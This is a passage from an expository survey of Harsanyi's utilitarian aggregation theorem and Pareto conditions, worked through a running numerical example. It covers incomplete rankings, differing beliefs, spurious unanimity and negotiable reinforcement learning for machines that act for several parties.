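Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, say that Harsanyi avoids Arrow's impossibility result by considering only preferences that fit expected utility theory and by dropping the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Weymark, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012), a chapter first published in 1991, classifies Harsanyi's theorem as a single-profile result, meaning that it concerns one list of objectives and one planner. If the objectives change, the planner may adopt completely different weights, whereas Arrow's independence condition links the social rankings of different profiles.

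Harsanyi's conditions also exclude less than Arrow's. A planner who puts all the weight on u1 satisfies Pareto preference, even though this makes the person with that objective a dictator. Strong Pareto rules this out when the objectives differ enough, but it still permits a weight of one in a million on everybody else.

The conflict with Arrow returns when somebody tries to turn the theorem into a rule for all profiles. The rule then needs a way of setting the units of each objective. One method, which economists call relative utilitarianism, stretches or shrinks every objective until its best and worst options are one unit apart, and then adds. In the running example the original ranges are 5 for u1, 4 for u2 and 1 for u3, so the scores are:

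- A: 4/5 − 1/4 + 1 = 1.55
- B: −1/5 + 3/4 + 1 = 1.55

Adding a bad plan, F, that loses 6 under u1 and changes nothing under u2 or u3 increases the range of u1 to 10. A's score falls to 1.15 and B's rises to 1.65. F breaks the tie between A and B, although it is the worst option overall and the values of A and B under each objective are unchanged. Arrow's independence condition forbids this kind of influence.

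### What the weights leave open

The theorem establishes that weights exist but does not determine how large they should be. Even "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units. In the current units, equal weights put A ahead of B by 4 to 3, but doubling u2 reverses that order. More generally, multiplying u2 by k gives A a score of 5 − k and B a score of 3k, so A wins only if k is below 1.25.

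Even when the units are settled, maximising a sum differs from passing the dominance test. In the current units A scores 4 and B scores 3, although A is a loss under u2. The even lottery between them passes the test but scores only 3.5. No weighting can put the lottery above both plans, because its score is always an average of theirs, so someone who maximises a weighted sum never needs to draw lots, except to break a tie.

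The forum post *A fungibility theorem* presents a related result that starts from policies and does not assume that the planner already has a utility function. If the available policies form a convex set, every undominated policy maximises some non-negative weighted sum of the objectives. For the even lottery, weights of 4 on u1, 5 on u2 and 0 on u3 work, since A and B then both score 11. But every other lottery between A and B also scores 11, so these weights can explain the choice of the even lottery only after it has been made.

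The planner's preferences do not always determine a single set of weights. If two policies differ only under u1, the weight on u1 must equal the planner's gain divided by the gain under u1. Without such pairs, different weights can describe the same planner. In the running example, u1 + u2 + u3 gives every option the same value as 15/11 of u1 plus 16/11 of u2, with no weight on u3. It also equals 19/11 of u1 plus 21/11 of u2 minus u3. The weight on u3 can therefore be 1, 0 or −1 for the same ranking, so a weight by itself is a poor measure of how well a planner treats somebody.

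Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined an observer who chooses policies without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. This observer would maximise average utility. But to do this, they must be able to compare being one person under policy A with being another person under policy B, which is the interpersonal comparison that was missing. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, but concedes that his theorems establish at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

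### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi believed that his theorem gave a new justification for utilitarianism, which judges policies by total well-being. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Amartya Sen's objection that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity.

Suppose that Ann's utility function gives three outcomes the values 0, 1 and 2. She is then indifferent between the middle outcome and an even chance of the other two. These values describe which risks she accepts, but the outcomes may give her 0, 1 and 4 units of well-being, with her utility being the square root of her well-being because she is cautious. If everyone is like Ann, a planner who adds up utilities is adding up square roots of well-being, and so thinks that raising one person from 0 to 4 is as good as raising two people from 0 to 1.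 A utilitarian, who adds up well-being itself, thinks it is twice as good.

Weymark's version of the objection, as Fleurbaey and Mongin restate it, is that even the addition depends on a convention. Suppose the planner ranks policies by the sum of two people's expected utilities. If we replace each expected utility U by e^U, each person's ranking of policies stays the same, and so does the planner's, but the planner's ranking is now given by the product of the new numbers. The rankings give no reason to describe the planner as adding rather than multiplying.

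Harsanyi replied that a planner who uses people's expected-utility functions to represent their interests has no reason to avoid calling those functions measures of welfare, and that avoiding the name would disguise how they were being used. Greaves suggests that the two men may have talked past each other because they held different views about meaning. Perhaps Harsanyi thought that a quantity needs a procedure to measure it, which choices under risk provide, while Sen was content to rely on introspection. She finds both views untenable. She instead defends Harsanyi by arguing that, before decision theory existed, the meaning of words like "well-being" did not determine whether Ann's scale was 0, 1, 2 or 0, 1, 4. On her account, Harsanyi proposed a way to make the word precise and then asked whether utilitarianism, understood that way, was true.

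This defence works only if the word did not already refer to some other scale. Someone who is confident that Ann gains three times as much from the second step as from the first will not accept that the dispute is only about the meaning of a word.

Fleurbaey and Mongin therefore grant Sen an independent scale of well-being and try to show that it must agree with Harsanyi's. They imagine a utilitarian who ranks outcomes without risk by total well-being, and assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies expected utility theory and Pareto indifference. Suppose Ann's and Ben's utilities are each the square root of their own well-being. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's ranking must match a weighted sum of the two square roots. The weights must be equal, because the utilitarian doesn't mind whether Ann has 4 and Ben 0 or the reverse. But equal weights rank giving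 Ann 4 and Ben 0 the same as giving each of them 1, while the utilitarian prefers the first because its total is higher. The assumptions are therefore inconsistent with square-root utilities.

The general proof excludes every other curved relationship in the same way, provided the outcomes are varied enough. Utility must then equal well-being up to the choice of zero and unit, so any planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions, utilitarian or not, maximises a weighted sum of well-being.

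A utilitarian can still reject the assumption about lotteries. Suppose Ann is cautious and prefers 1 unit of well-being for certain to a 40 per cent chance of 4 units, because her expected utilities are 1 and 0.8. A utilitarian who thinks she is too cautious could maximise expected well-being and give her the gamble, which averages 1.6 units. Overruling Ann's preference in this way violates the Pareto condition. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that people may reject the Pareto condition or expected utility on their merits. They answer the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, without claiming to show that utilitarianism is true.

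### Fair chances and equal results

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, criticized the assumption that a planner should follow expected utility theory. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal claims to an indivisible good that is worth the same to either of them. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, so a planner who follows expected utility theory must be indifferent between tossing a coin and simply choosing one of them. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both of them a chance.

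A planner can share this view without overruling a unanimous group. For example, a planner who ranks policies by the product of Ann's and Ben's expected gains values the coin toss at 1/4 and either direct gift at 0. This planner keeps the Pareto condition but rejects independence for social rankings, so Harsanyi's conclusion does not follow.

Harsanyi denied that planners are exempt from the rules of rational choice. One argument for his view is that a planner who strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving Ann the good seems to have a reason to toss again if the coin favours her. Diamond's supporters can answer that Ann has now won a fair draw and has a claim she lacked before.

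But that answer also suggests a way to keep expected utility, which is to treat "Ann receives the good after a fair draw" and "Ann receives the good because the planner chose her" as different outcomes with different values. However, if any feature of the procedure can enter the description of an outcome, expected utility theory excludes very few choices. Another option is to keep adding up the value of people's prospects while letting a chance be worth more to a person than expected utility implies. If the good is worth 1 to each person and a half chance of it is worth 0.6, the coin toss totals 1.2 and beats giving the good to either directly, which totals 1. The individuals' rankings then violate expected utility, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply.

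The Pareto condition has a separate problem with equality. For example, two policies might each depend on one coin toss. Under the first, Ann and Ben both gain 1 on heads and nothing on tails. Under the second, Ann gains 1 on heads and Ben gains 1 on tails. Each person has a half chance of gaining 1 under either policy, so Pareto indifference requires treating the policies as equally good. But Ann and Ben always end up equal under the first policy and never under the second. Greaves observes that someone who values equality of well-being in itself has a principled reason to reject a Pareto condition that applies before the uncertainty resolves. The dominance test relies on the same kind of comparison, so it also does not account for whether people will end up equal.

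### Incomplete rankings

Harsanyi assumes that everyone, including the planner, can rank every pair of policies. Danan and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, each person and the planner has a set of utility functions, and ranks one policy at least as high as another only when it scores at least as high on every function in that set. Given a technical condition, the planner satisfies Pareto preference exactly when each function in the planner's set is a non-negative weighted sum of one function from each individual's set, plus a constant if necessary.

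If Pareto indifference is the only condition, the planner can do stranger things, as Danan and colleagues show in an example with four outcomes and two people. The second person is undecided between two views and also considers every average of them.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2, first view | Person 2, second view | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
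| w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No two different lotteries over these outcomes are equally good for both people under all their views, so Pareto indifference places no restriction on the planner. The planner's function equals Person 1's function, plus twice Person 2's first view, minus Person 2's second view. It cannot be written as a weighted sum of Person 1's function and a single view of Person 2, plus a constant. Every function gives w the value 0, so the constant must be 0. Matching the planner's value for y then requires a weight of 1 on Person 1, and matching z requires a weight of 1 on Person 2. To match x, Person 2 would have to value it at 3, but all of Person 2's views value it between −1 and 1.

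Because of the negative weight, the planner prefers an even chance of x or w to an even chance of y or z, by 2 to 1, even though both people regard the y–z lottery as at least as good. Person 1 is indifferent, with an expected utility of 0.5 from each lottery. Person 2 is also indifferent on the first view and prefers the y–z lottery on the second, by 0.5 to −0.5. Pareto preference therefore excludes this planner.

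Even planners who satisfy Pareto preference may choose weights and views together. In a variation on the example, the planner considers two functions. One gives a weight of 3/4 to Person 1 and 1/4 to Person 2's first view. The other gives a weight of 1/4 to Person 1 and 3/4 to Person 2's second view. Person 2's weight depends on which of their views the planner uses, so separate lists of acceptable weights and acceptable views cannot describe the planner.

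If the individuals have complete rankings but the planner does not, the planner's set amounts to a set of weightings. A planner who admits every non-negative weighting ranks policies by Pareto dominance, and one who admits a single weighting is the planner in Harsanyi's theorem. Sen's partial comparisons fall between these extremes because they allow a range of exchange rates between u1 and u2.

The technical condition is that the set of all weighted sums, with constants, must be *closed*, meaning that it contains the limits of its own members. The earlier example with a disc of objectives violates it, and the numbers show how. Person 1 values x, y, z and w at −1, 1, 0 and 0. For every point (s, t) in a disc of radius 1, Person 2 has a view that values them at 1, s, t and −1 − s − t. The planner's values are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Choose views at the edge of the disc, with s close to −1:

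| t | Weight on Person 1 | Weight on Person 2 | Weighted sum for x, y, z, w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 1, −0.95, 1, −1.05 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 100 | 1, −0.995, 1, −1.005 |

The sums approach the planner's values as the weights grow, but no finite weights make the two equal, so a weighted sum cannot describe the planner even though the planner never violates Pareto preference. Danan and colleagues prove that this problem does not arise if each person's set comes from a finite list of utility functions, or if the individuals' preferences meet a condition of minimal agreement. A committee whose members each hesitate between a few objectives can therefore ignore the problem.

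### Respecting shared hesitation

Pareto preference limits which functions a planner may use, but it doesn't require the planner to use all the views that people hold. Suppose two committee members are both undecided between u1 and u2, so they cannot rank A against doing nothing. A planner who uses only u1 + u2 satisfies Pareto preference. That sum is 3 for A and 0 for doing nothing, so the planner ranks A higher, although nobody on the committee does.

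Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a further condition, Pareto*, under which the planner must not regard P as at least as good as Q if no individual does. This prevents the planner in the example from ranking A above doing nothing. They prove that Pareto* holds exactly when, for every way of picking one utility function from each person's set, the planner's set includes a weighted sum of the picked functions whose weights are non-negative and not all zero. They assume that all the functions agree on the strict ranking of at least one pair of outcomes. The proof again separates two convex sets and turns the separating surface into a pair of lotteries.

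Pareto preference requires every function the planner uses to come from some combination of individual functions, and Pareto*, conversely, requires every such combination to supply a function that the planner uses. Together they imply that if everybody has the same set of functions, the planner must have that set too, apart from differences of zero and unit.

Whether a planner should accept Pareto* depends on why people hesitate. If the two members are torn between values, a planner who decides for them adds a judgement they declined to make. If they lack a fact the planner knows, their shared hesitation is a weaker reason for the planner to hesitate. Pareto* also has no effect on the comparison if even one member regards A as at least as good as doing nothing.

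### When unanimity holds only approximately

Real planners may sometimes overrule a unanimous group. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that the theorem still holds approximately when departures from the Pareto condition are small. Suppose that whenever every objective values P at least as highly as Q, the planner's expected utility for P is at most ε below that for Q. Then some non-negative weighted sum of the objectives, plus a constant, is within ε/2 of the planner's utility for every policy. The converse also holds. Under mild conditions, which are met when the list of outcomes is finite, the distance from the planner's utility to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation.

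The planner who values A at 2, B at −1 and doing nothing at 0 provides a check. This planner's worst violation is the one already described, turning down a lottery that no objective counts as a loss, at a cost of 0.4. The nearest weighted sum should therefore be 0.2 away, and it is 0.6·u1 − 0.2:

| | Planner's value | 0.6·u1 − 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | −0.2 |
| A | 2 | 2.2 |
| B | −1 | −0.8 |

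The size of ε can only be judged relative to the planner's scale. Here the worst violation is 0.4 on a scale that runs from −1 to 2, and multiplying all the planner's values by 10 would make it 4. Changing the units of the individual objectives doesn't affect ε, because the weights can be adjusted to compensate.

Small violations do not guarantee that the planner treats everyone tolerably. In this example, the nearest weighted sum gives u2 no weight. The approximation is also not always informative. In another of Nascimento's examples, two people have exactly opposite preferences about the first of three outcomes, and neither distinguishes the second from the third. A weighted sum can come within 0.05 of the planner's values if they are 0, 0.9 and 1, but no closer than 0.5 if they are 0, 0 and 1, which is no better than assigning 0.5 to every outcome.

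### Large populations and applied welfare analysis

Economists who study price changes or trade policy deal with millions of consumers, whom they often model as a continuous population. Lin Zhou extended Harsanyi's theorem to such populations in 1997. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey present a version that assumes utilities vary continuously across the population and everyone strictly prefers the same lottery in at least one pair. Under these assumptions, a planner who satisfies Pareto preference maximises an average of individual utilities, weighted by some distribution over the population.

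In applied work, economists average over the actual population. The theorem does not tie its weights to population shares, so a group containing 1 per cent of consumers might receive half the weight. Averaging over the actual population also requires choosing units for utility. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey give an example with two equally large groups and an option worth 1 to its supporters and −1 to its opponents. In the first group 90 per cent support it, and in the second 30 per cent do. Adding the two groups' averages gives (0.9 − 0.1) + (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.4, so the option seems worthwhile. If the second group's utilities are three times as large, the total becomes 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. Observing people's choices cannot show which calculation is right.

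A common alternative is to measure everything in money. A consumer's *compensating variation* is the amount one could take from them after a change while leaving them as well off as before, and it is negative if the change hurts them. Researchers usually average these amounts, but this also sets weights on people's utilities. If an extra pound is worth 2 units of utility to Ann and 1 to Ben, a gain of one unit of utility counts as 50p for Ann and £1 for Ben. Since an extra pound usually matters less to richer people, averaging in pounds tends to give them more weight.

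The median avoids some of this because it depends more on who gains and who loses than on the size of extreme gains. Suppose a price change is worth −£1, −£1 and £5 to three consumers. The average is £1 and the median is −£1, so whether to adopt the change depends on which measure is used. However, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prove that when lotteries are available, the median conflicts with the Pareto condition if we also assume that a lottery between two changes with negative medians is worse than the status quo.

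The running example shows why. Suppose half the consumers have u1 and half have u2, both measured in pounds. A and B each hurt half the consumers, and the paper's median is the lower of the two middle values when they differ, so it is −1 for both plans. The assumption then ranks the status quo above every lottery between A and B. But the even lottery has an expected gain of 1.5 under u1 and 1 under u2, so every consumer prefers it to the status quo.

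Their solution is to average choice probabilities instead of utilities. If the two groups in the earlier example have equal weight, the planner chooses the option with probability (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. Tripling the second group's utilities leaves this probability unchanged. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey show that this averaging is equivalent to a Pareto condition on the probabilities. For instance, if every group chooses one option at least twice as often as another, the planner must do so too. The rule also justifies the median, which is the payment at which a planner who weights consumers equally would be as likely to choose the new prices as the old.

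This planner does not have to compare the strength of people's preferences, but leaves policy partly to chance. If 60 per cent of the population favours an option, the planner still rejects it four times in ten. A ruinous loss also affects the probabilities no more than a trivial one, unless the planner gives extra weight to the group that suffers it. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey allow the weights to reflect such judgements, but the planner has to justify the weights on grounds outside the theorem.

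## When objectives come with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem and most of the examples so far assume that everyone assigns the same probabilities to a policy's outcomes. But people who disagree about values often disagree about facts too, and then they may all expect to gain from a policy that is certain to hurt one of them badly.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. For each man, winning is worth 1, losing is worth −5 and calling the duel off is worth 0, so the two payoffs from a duel add up to −4 whoever wins. If each gives himself a 90 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the duel dominates calling it off. But no shared belief would make both men willing to fight, because each needs a chance of more than 5/6 and their chances would have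 to add up to 1.

### Spurious unanimity

Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his main example, a poor, traditional country is considering a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to bring a large influx of foreign goods and people. The other loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to add only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks their agreement gives an international organisation no reason to pay for it.

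He argues that a planner who ranks policies for a group needs reasons for the ranking. A preference alone is not such a reason, since it may express a mere taste or overlook important consequences. The planner therefore has to ask why people hold the preference. If their reasons conflict, and the planner may use only the group's own preferences and reasons, the planner has no basis for a ranking. The bridge may still be a good idea, but unanimity is not a sufficient reason to build it. The argument applies even if everyone is perfectly rational.

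People who disagree about both outcomes and probabilities can still prefer the same plan. Suppose two people disagree about which of two outcomes is better, and one thinks the chance of a wet winter is 70 per cent while the other thinks it is 60 per cent. The first person gives a probability of 0.539 to the event that the winter is wet and a number drawn at random from 1 to 100 is 77 or lower. The second gives it 0.462. Both therefore prefer a plan that delivers the first person's favourite outcome if the event occurs, and the second person's favourite otherwise, to the plan that swaps the two outcomes. Mongin shows that any difference in beliefs, combined with opposite tastes about some pair of outcomes, produces infinitely many cases like this.

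He also thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody disagrees about the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor better off. Cynics want the old way of life destroyed and dislike helping the poor, while sentimentalists have the opposite preferences. Each group thinks the effect it wants matters more, so both support the bridge. If this agreement is spurious, so is the agreement on the even lottery in the running example, which the person with u1 supports because it may lead to A and the person with u2 supports because it may lead to B.

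Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept agreements based on different tastes. They compare a trade of fruit with a bet. Alice values an apple as much as two bananas, Bob has the opposite taste, and each gains when she swaps her banana for his apple. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a 1/3 chance, and they bet a dollar on it. The two trades have the same mathematics, but Alice and Bob can both be right about what they like, which is not true of Ann and Bill's beliefs about oil.

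This distinction is convincing when the objectives represent people's own interests, because someone who gets the fruit they prefer has gained something. Mongin's broader objection is stronger when the objectives are judgements about what is good for a country. A planner who endorses the bridge as good for the country has to decide whether losing the old way of life is good or bad, and the unanimous vote doesn't show which it is.

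### Where Harsanyi's proof fails

Let u1 and u2 in the running example be the interests of two people, and leave out u3, which gains 1 from either plan. The first person thinks the probability of a wet winter is 0.7, and the second thinks it is 0.3. The weather makes no difference to what A or B is worth to either of them. Now consider a *winter plan*, which adopts A after a wet winter and B after a dry one:

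- the first person expects 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5
- the second person expects 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8

Both prefer this to the even lottery, which is worth 1.5 and 1.

Harsanyi's proof requires a policy to be the same lottery for everyone. The winter plan is not, because the first person sees it as a 70 per cent chance of A and the second sees it as a 30 per cent chance.

We can repair the proof by replacing its one number per outcome with one for each combination of a winter and an outcome, namely the probability of that winter multiplied by the utility of that outcome. The separation argument then works as before. A planner who respects every unanimous preference must value outcome x in winter s at

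w1 · P1(s) · u1(x) + w2 · P2(s) · u2(x),

apart from a constant for each winter. Here P1(s) and P2(s) are the probabilities that the two people give to that winter. But a planner who follows expected utility theory must value the same combination at P0(s) · u0(x), using one belief and one utility function. With equal weights, the first formula gives:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Wet winter | 2.5 | 0.2 |
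| Dry winter | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Plan A is better after a wet winter and plan B after a dry one, although the weather doesn't change the value of either plan to anyone. No single utility function over outcomes can produce this reversal. The two formulas agree only if one person's weight is zero or the two people have the same beliefs or the same tastes. If they have the same tastes, the planner can average their probabilities.

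Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility theorem of this kind in 1979, and Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish gave a two-person version in 1989. Mongin proved one in 1995 for any finite group, assuming that the planner and the members satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, which extend expected utility theory to personal probabilities. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, a planner who follows every unanimous strict preference must copy some member's probabilities or some member's utility function, and no planner who satisfies the axioms can also meet the strong Pareto condition.

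According to Mongin, most writers respond by keeping the axioms for the planner and giving up the Pareto condition. The duel gives an independent reason to do so. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler also worry that a ruling party could use the impossibility of combining everyone's preferences as an excuse not to try to represent the minority. They reply that the theorem does not justify this, because it assumes that the planner must respect agreements like the one between the duellists.

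### Less certain beliefs

Differences in belief still constrain a planner when people hold their beliefs less firmly. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) studies people who, like Bewley's decision-maker, have a set of probabilities instead of a single one. If the planner follows every unanimous preference, its own probabilities must lie in the set of every person with a positive weight. For example, if one person puts the chance of a wet winter between 0.4 and 0.6 and another puts it between 0.5 and 0.8, the planner can use probabilities from 0.5 to 0.6. If the sets do not overlap, the planner has to give somebody a weight of zero.

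Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlapping sets may not be enough when people find some probabilities more plausible than others. In his model, a person ranks P at least as high as Q if, for every belief p,

EUₚ(P) + c(p) ≥ EUₚ(Q),

where EUₚ is expected utility calculated with p. The allowance c(p) is zero for the beliefs that the person finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones, so an implausible belief can block a preference only if it implies a large loss. Nakamura assumes that each person cares about some choice to which everyone else is indifferent. He proves that the planner's allowance for any belief must then be at least as large as each person's allowance multiplied by that person's weight. The planner's allowance must be zero for some belief, so everyone with a positive weight must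 count that belief among their most plausible.

Suppose two people consider every probability of a wet winter at least somewhat plausible, but one finds 50 per cent most plausible and the other 51 per cent. A planner who meets the Pareto condition must then ignore one of them completely, even though they hardly disagree.

This result is about respecting unanimity exactly. If the planner used 50.5 per cent instead, the error in judging either person's expected gain would be at most 0.5 per cent of the amount at stake. The planner would overrule the two people only when at least one of them expected to gain very little relative to the stakes. Nakamura's rankings can also violate transitivity, and he acknowledges that using such rankings for social decisions is controversial. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against treating the Pareto condition as absolute, though it gives little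 support to ignoring people's preferences in practice.

### Agreement on shared probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict the Pareto condition to policies whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone accepts, such as a plan that depends on a fair coin. If everyone is indifferent between two such policies, the planner must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions plus a constant, and the planner's probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. The weights for beliefs can differ from those for utilities.

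The condition does not apply to the duel, because the two men disagree about the odds. A planner who gives their utilities equal weight would still reject the duel, since the total is −4 whoever wins. Such a planner would also be indifferent between the winter plan and the even lottery, although both people prefer the winter plan. The average probability of a wet winter is 0.5, so each option is worth 2.5 in total.

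Averaging beliefs can be a mistake if people have private information. Mongin illustrates this with an urn containing only a few white balls, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it, put it back and tell only the planner how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a black ball says 90 per cent, and someone who has drawn a white ball says 10 per cent. If both say 10 per cent, any average of their beliefs is also 10 per cent. But the planner can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even.

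The two people would correct themselves if they could talk to each other, so the example applies only where they have not shared what they know. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the related objection that the restricted Pareto condition can force the planner to follow a unanimous preference everyone would give up after pooling their information. A planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition would also know enough to pool the information for them.

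### A belief under which everyone gains

The *No-Betting-Pareto* condition of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler has two parts. Everyone affected by a change must prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one belief, which nobody needs to hold, under which they would all gain. The duel fails the second part because the first man gains only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, while the second gains only if that chance is below 1/6.

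Many agreements between people with different beliefs do pass. Agnes has an idea for a company that will either earn $10 million or lose an initial $1 million. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success but will not risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30 per cent, but he will invest the $1 million for half the profit because he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would expect to gain if they shared either belief, so the deal's appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

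The theorem of the alternative used earlier to determine when no mixture of policies passes the dominance test also applies here, with states of the world in place of policies. There is a single belief under which everyone gains unless some weighting of the people makes their total gain zero or less in every state. Equal weights do this for the duel. A regulator can therefore check whether any single belief would have both pension funds gain from a trade without knowing what either fund believes, provided it knows their utility functions and the possible results.

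However, the condition allows beliefs that everyone rejects. Suppose we add a state in which both pistols misfire and the men become friends for life, worth 10 to each. Both men think this is impossible, but if they shared a belief that it was very likely, both would want the duel, so the duel now passes the condition. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler defend using beliefs that nobody holds, because people who disagree may all be wrong, but they recognise that the states must be chosen carefully.

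### Every mixture of the beliefs people hold

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, consider only the beliefs that people actually hold and averages of them. By their criterion, one policy is better than another if its total expected utility, for given weights on people, is higher under all of these beliefs. In the duel, these beliefs put the first man's chance of winning between 10 and 90 per cent. With equal weights, total expected utility is −4 under all of them, so the duel is worse than no duel. It remains worse unless one man's utility counts for more than eleven times as much as the other's, in which case the criterion does not rank the two options.

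They also have a version that needs no weights, which they illustrate with a bet between two economists about the filling of a pillow. Joe put the chance that it was natural at 90 per cent, and Bob put it at 10 per cent. Settling the bet meant cutting the pillow open. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 on a replacement, so each expected to make $35. By Joe's belief, though, Bob would lose $85 on average, so both would do better if Bob gave Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone. Under any average of their beliefs, some payment without the bet would leave both better off than the bet, which makes the bet inefficient.

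This criterion can count a spurious agreement as a mistake, while the conditions that only withdraw support from the agreement cannot. It also leaves more cases open. For example, if Bob thought the pillow was poisonous and that destroying it would bring the public a $100 benefit, the bet's total would be positive by his belief and negative by Joe's.

### Preferences that survive doubt

Under the robust rule of Danan and colleagues, society follows a unanimous preference if it holds under every belief in each person's set. The duel meets this condition only if each man is sure that his chance of winning is above 5/6. Their sets of beliefs then cannot overlap, so society can satisfy the rule only by ignoring one of the men. If the sets do overlap, at least one man has too much doubt for the duel to meet the condition.

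Danan and colleagues offer a weaker rule for cases where the robust rule would exclude somebody. It applies only to policies whose possible outcomes everyone values in the same way, so it doesn't cover the duel, where the men want opposite results. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) points out that the criterion of Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong is a special case of this approach.

The conditions treat the duel and the winter plan differently:

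| Condition | Duel compared with no duel | Winter plan compared with the even lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains by their own beliefs | Passes | Passes |
| Applies only to shared probabilities | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Everyone also gains under some single belief | Fails | Fails |
| Higher total under every mixture of beliefs, with equal weights | Duel is worse | No ranking |
| Preference holds throughout each person's set of beliefs | Passes only if each man is sure his chance is above 5/6 | Passes only if each person is sure which winter is likelier |
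| Applies only to shared tastes | Does not apply | Does not apply |

### Weights that change over time

The repaired version of Harsanyi's proof multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to the winter that occurred. Critch (2017) found in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* that the same reweighting occurs whenever a machine makes a series of decisions for several parties with different beliefs. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) developed the result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and examined how a simple agent built on it behaves.

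A policy is Pareto-optimal in their sense if no other policy dominates it when each party judges by its own beliefs. After a series of observations h, such a policy chooses the action a that maximises

Σ wᵢ · Pᵢ(h) · Eᵢ[uᵢ | h, a], summing over the parties i.

The starting weights wᵢ are fixed when the parties make their agreement. Pᵢ(h) is the probability that party i assigned in advance to the observations in h, given the machine's earlier actions. Eᵢ is the expected utility under party i's updated beliefs. A party that predicted the observations better gains influence over later decisions.

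Under the winter plan, the machine starts with equal weights and observes the weather before choosing between A and B. After a wet winter the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so A scores 2.5 and B scores 0.2. After a dry winter the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so B scores 1.8 and A scores 0.5. If the machine observed two winters before choosing, and both people thought the winters were independent, the weights after two wet winters would be 0.49 and 0.09. The first person would then count for more than five times as much as the second. A machine with fixed weights of 4 and 5 could choose the even lottery, but both people would prefer the winter plan.

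The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities given new evidence, with wᵢ as the initial probability. This makes good sense if the objectives are guesses at what one person wants and each guess comes with its own predictions, because the machine is then learning which guess is right. It makes less sense if the objectives belong to two people with separate interests, because being right about the weather does not make someone's interests more important.

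Whether the shift is a fair bargain depends partly on the alternative. If both people assigned probability q to a wet winter, they would value the winter plan the same as a lottery that gives A with probability q. Compared with the even lottery, the first person would gain only if q were above 0.5, and the second only if it were below. Their shared preference for the winter plan over the even lottery is therefore spurious, like Ann and Bill's bet on oil. But compared with doing nothing, both gain at every q between 0.2 and 0.75, a range that includes both of their actual beliefs. The plan also destroys nothing, whereas the duel leaves the two men 4 worse off in total, whoever wins.

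This seems fair for parties who negotiate for themselves, understand the terms and can bear to lose, and without such a clause they might not agree to share a machine at all. The case is weaker when somebody else negotiates for them, as a government does for its citizens. An overconfident party can give up almost all its future influence, and a party that gave zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its weight. The negotiators could prevent this by setting a minimum weight for each party. But if the minimum ever changed a decision, there could be another policy that every party expected, by its own beliefs, to be better.

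## Choosing when several policies pass, or none

Every lottery that gives A a probability p from 0.2 to 0.75 dominates doing nothing, but none of these lotteries dominates another. The person with u1 wants p to be as high as possible, and the person with u2 wants it as low as possible. The decision-maker needs another rule to choose one lottery, and the usual rules all require some comparison between objectives that the dominance test doesn't need.

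### Four rules and their results

The gains over doing nothing are g1 = 5p − 1, g2 = 3 − 4p and g3 = 1. The two linear programmes that test for dominance can also serve as rules for choosing a lottery. The one for ordinary dominance finds the passing lottery with the highest total:

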